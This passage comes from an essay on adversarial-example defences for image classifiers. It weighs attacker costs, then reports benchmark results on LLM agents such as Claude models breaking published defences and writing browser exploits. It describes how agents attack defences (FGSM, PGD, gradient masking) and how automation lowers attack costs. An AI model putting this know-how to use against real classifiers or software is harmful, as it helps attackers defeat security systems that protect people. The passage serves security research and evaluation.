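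The opposing view is that real attackers have limits. Taran and colleagues question whether white-box attacks apply to real systems at all, and Apruzzese and colleagues base their case on the observation that real attackers rarely compute gradients. An attacker who has to stay below a filter's query limit, or who can't program a stand-in, may give up and try something else. This argument requires the defender to know those limits and the limits to hold for as long as the system is in use. It also assumes that nobody with more resources will share a finished attack.

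Cryptographic systems can be secure solely because breaking them would take too much computation. Garg and colleagues (2020) make a theoretical argument that a classifier could be safe in the same way, with adversarial examples that exist but are computationally infeasible to find. Rusu and colleagues accept this argument but note that building such a classifier for a task like image recognition remained an open problem.

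Existing pipelines add much less work for an attacker. Slowing a pipeline from one second to ten multiplies the attacker's work by ten, while adding four bits to a cryptographic key multiplies it by sixteen and adds almost no work for the defender. A slow stage also adds to the defender's work. A diffusion purifier has to clean every image, including the harmless ones, and an attack on it consists mostly of running the same purifier many times, so adding denoising steps increases both sides' computation by about the same factor.

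It also matters how often the attacker has to pay.

| Source of difficulty | What the attacker has to do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Secret design | Identify the stages, by queries or from a leak | Once per design |
| Complicated design | Write an attack that handles every stage | Once per design |
| Secret key | Learn the key, or train a bypass | Once per key |
| Slow stages | Pay for the computation | For each new example |
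| Query limits | Spread queries over time or accounts | For each new example, unless a surrogate works |

Suppose an expert needs two weeks, worth $10,000, to break an image filter. After that, each altered image costs 10 cents to make and earns the attacker $1, so the attacker breaks even after 11,112 images. If a slow stage makes each image 60 times as expensive, the cost rises to $6 and the attack loses money at any volume. That would deter this attacker, but not one who needs a single image for a $50,000 fraud or one who can use the same altered image thousands of times.

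Complexity mainly raises the $10,000 development cost, which only the first attacker pays. Anyone who gets the finished code pays 10 cents an image. Reuse is already common in ordinary computer security, where Metasploit, a widely used toolkit, comes with ready-made exploits for many common vulnerabilities. Attack methods also carry over between defences, as BPDA and EOT did in 2018. Giving each device its own key can limit this reuse if examples made for one key don't work on the next. Changing only the stage in front of a shared classifier is not enough, since adversarial images made for one diffusion purifier fooled eight other systems about 80% of the time.

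Complexity also makes a defence harder for honest testers to evaluate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that insufficiently rigorous evaluations have often held back progress, even in work on small changes to images. A tester with only a week may stop before a highly motivated attacker would, making the defence look better than it is.

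### Can language models do the expert's work?

The argument from limited skill depends on experts being scarce. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents, large language models that can write and run code and use the results to decide what to do next, could replace those experts. Each agent received the code of a published image defence and 1,000 images. Without human help, it had to alter the images within a standard limit on how much each could change. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its normal level.

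The benchmark has 75 defences in two groups. The first contains 24 published defences that Google researchers rewrote as simply as possible for a self-study course. The other 51 use the research code as it was originally released.

| Attacker | Simplified exercises broken | Original research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
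| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 differ by only one defence on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in original code. Skill on tidy problems was therefore a poor guide to skill on real code. The exact figures are uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper gives Sonnet 3.5's score on original code as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 of 51 in another. The two groups also contain different defences, so some of the gap may come from the defences themselves rather than the state of their code.

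That version, by Carlini and colleagues, also shows where the agents got stuck. They had to run each defence as a single function from image to label, make that function differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and then extend the attack to PGD. Of the 51 original defences, Sonnet 3.7 got 31 through the first step, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the fourth.

Half of the agent's 40 failures came before it needed a gradient. Many defences altered the image with long stretches of ordinary Python that the agent couldn't convert, and the relevant flaw was often buried in a thousand lines of unrelated code. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but rejected it because the outputs didn't match exactly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions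 that this version doesn't have.

The other 20 failures involved the gradient. Nine defences contained a step with no simple derivative, and in the remaining 11 the agent had a gradient but couldn't turn it into a successful attack. In one case, its attempted solution was a gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels. When gradients were masked, the agent never found the remedy by itself.

Giving the agents the paper describing a defence didn't improve their results, and giving them a published attack on it didn't help significantly. These models needed working code, not just a description, to reuse an attack. But an attempt cost only $0.51 per defence with Sonnet 3.5 and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, the most expensive model tested.

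### What has changed since 2025

Nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench scores for the models of 2026. The public log of the benchmark's runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Sonnet 3.7. Results from conventional software security suggest that models now have much less difficulty with messy code. The Decoder, in *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, describes tests on 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, ran its own commands on the target system for 21 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so for two. Anthropic has since reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's security tests, including those on Firefox and open-source software.

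A model that can exploit a browser engine should be able to run an old TensorFlow program, so most of Sonnet 3.7's first 20 failures would probably disappear. Browser tests are weaker evidence about the other 20, because they don't require noticing that a gradient is misleading and replacing it. But the remedies are public, and an agent can check each attempt by measuring the classifier's accuracy, or switch to a gradient-free attack. The 37% from 2025 is best treated as a minimum for current agents.

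AI agents have also made long searches cheaper. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the remark that an agent "never gets bored" and will go on searching for as long as it is told to. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, writes of hacking in general that agents can overwhelm defences just by carrying out known methods faster. If a $4 agent run can replace the $10,000 expert in the example above, the attacker breaks even after five images instead of 11,112. Where a slow stage makes each image cost $6 to alter, that cost stays the same.
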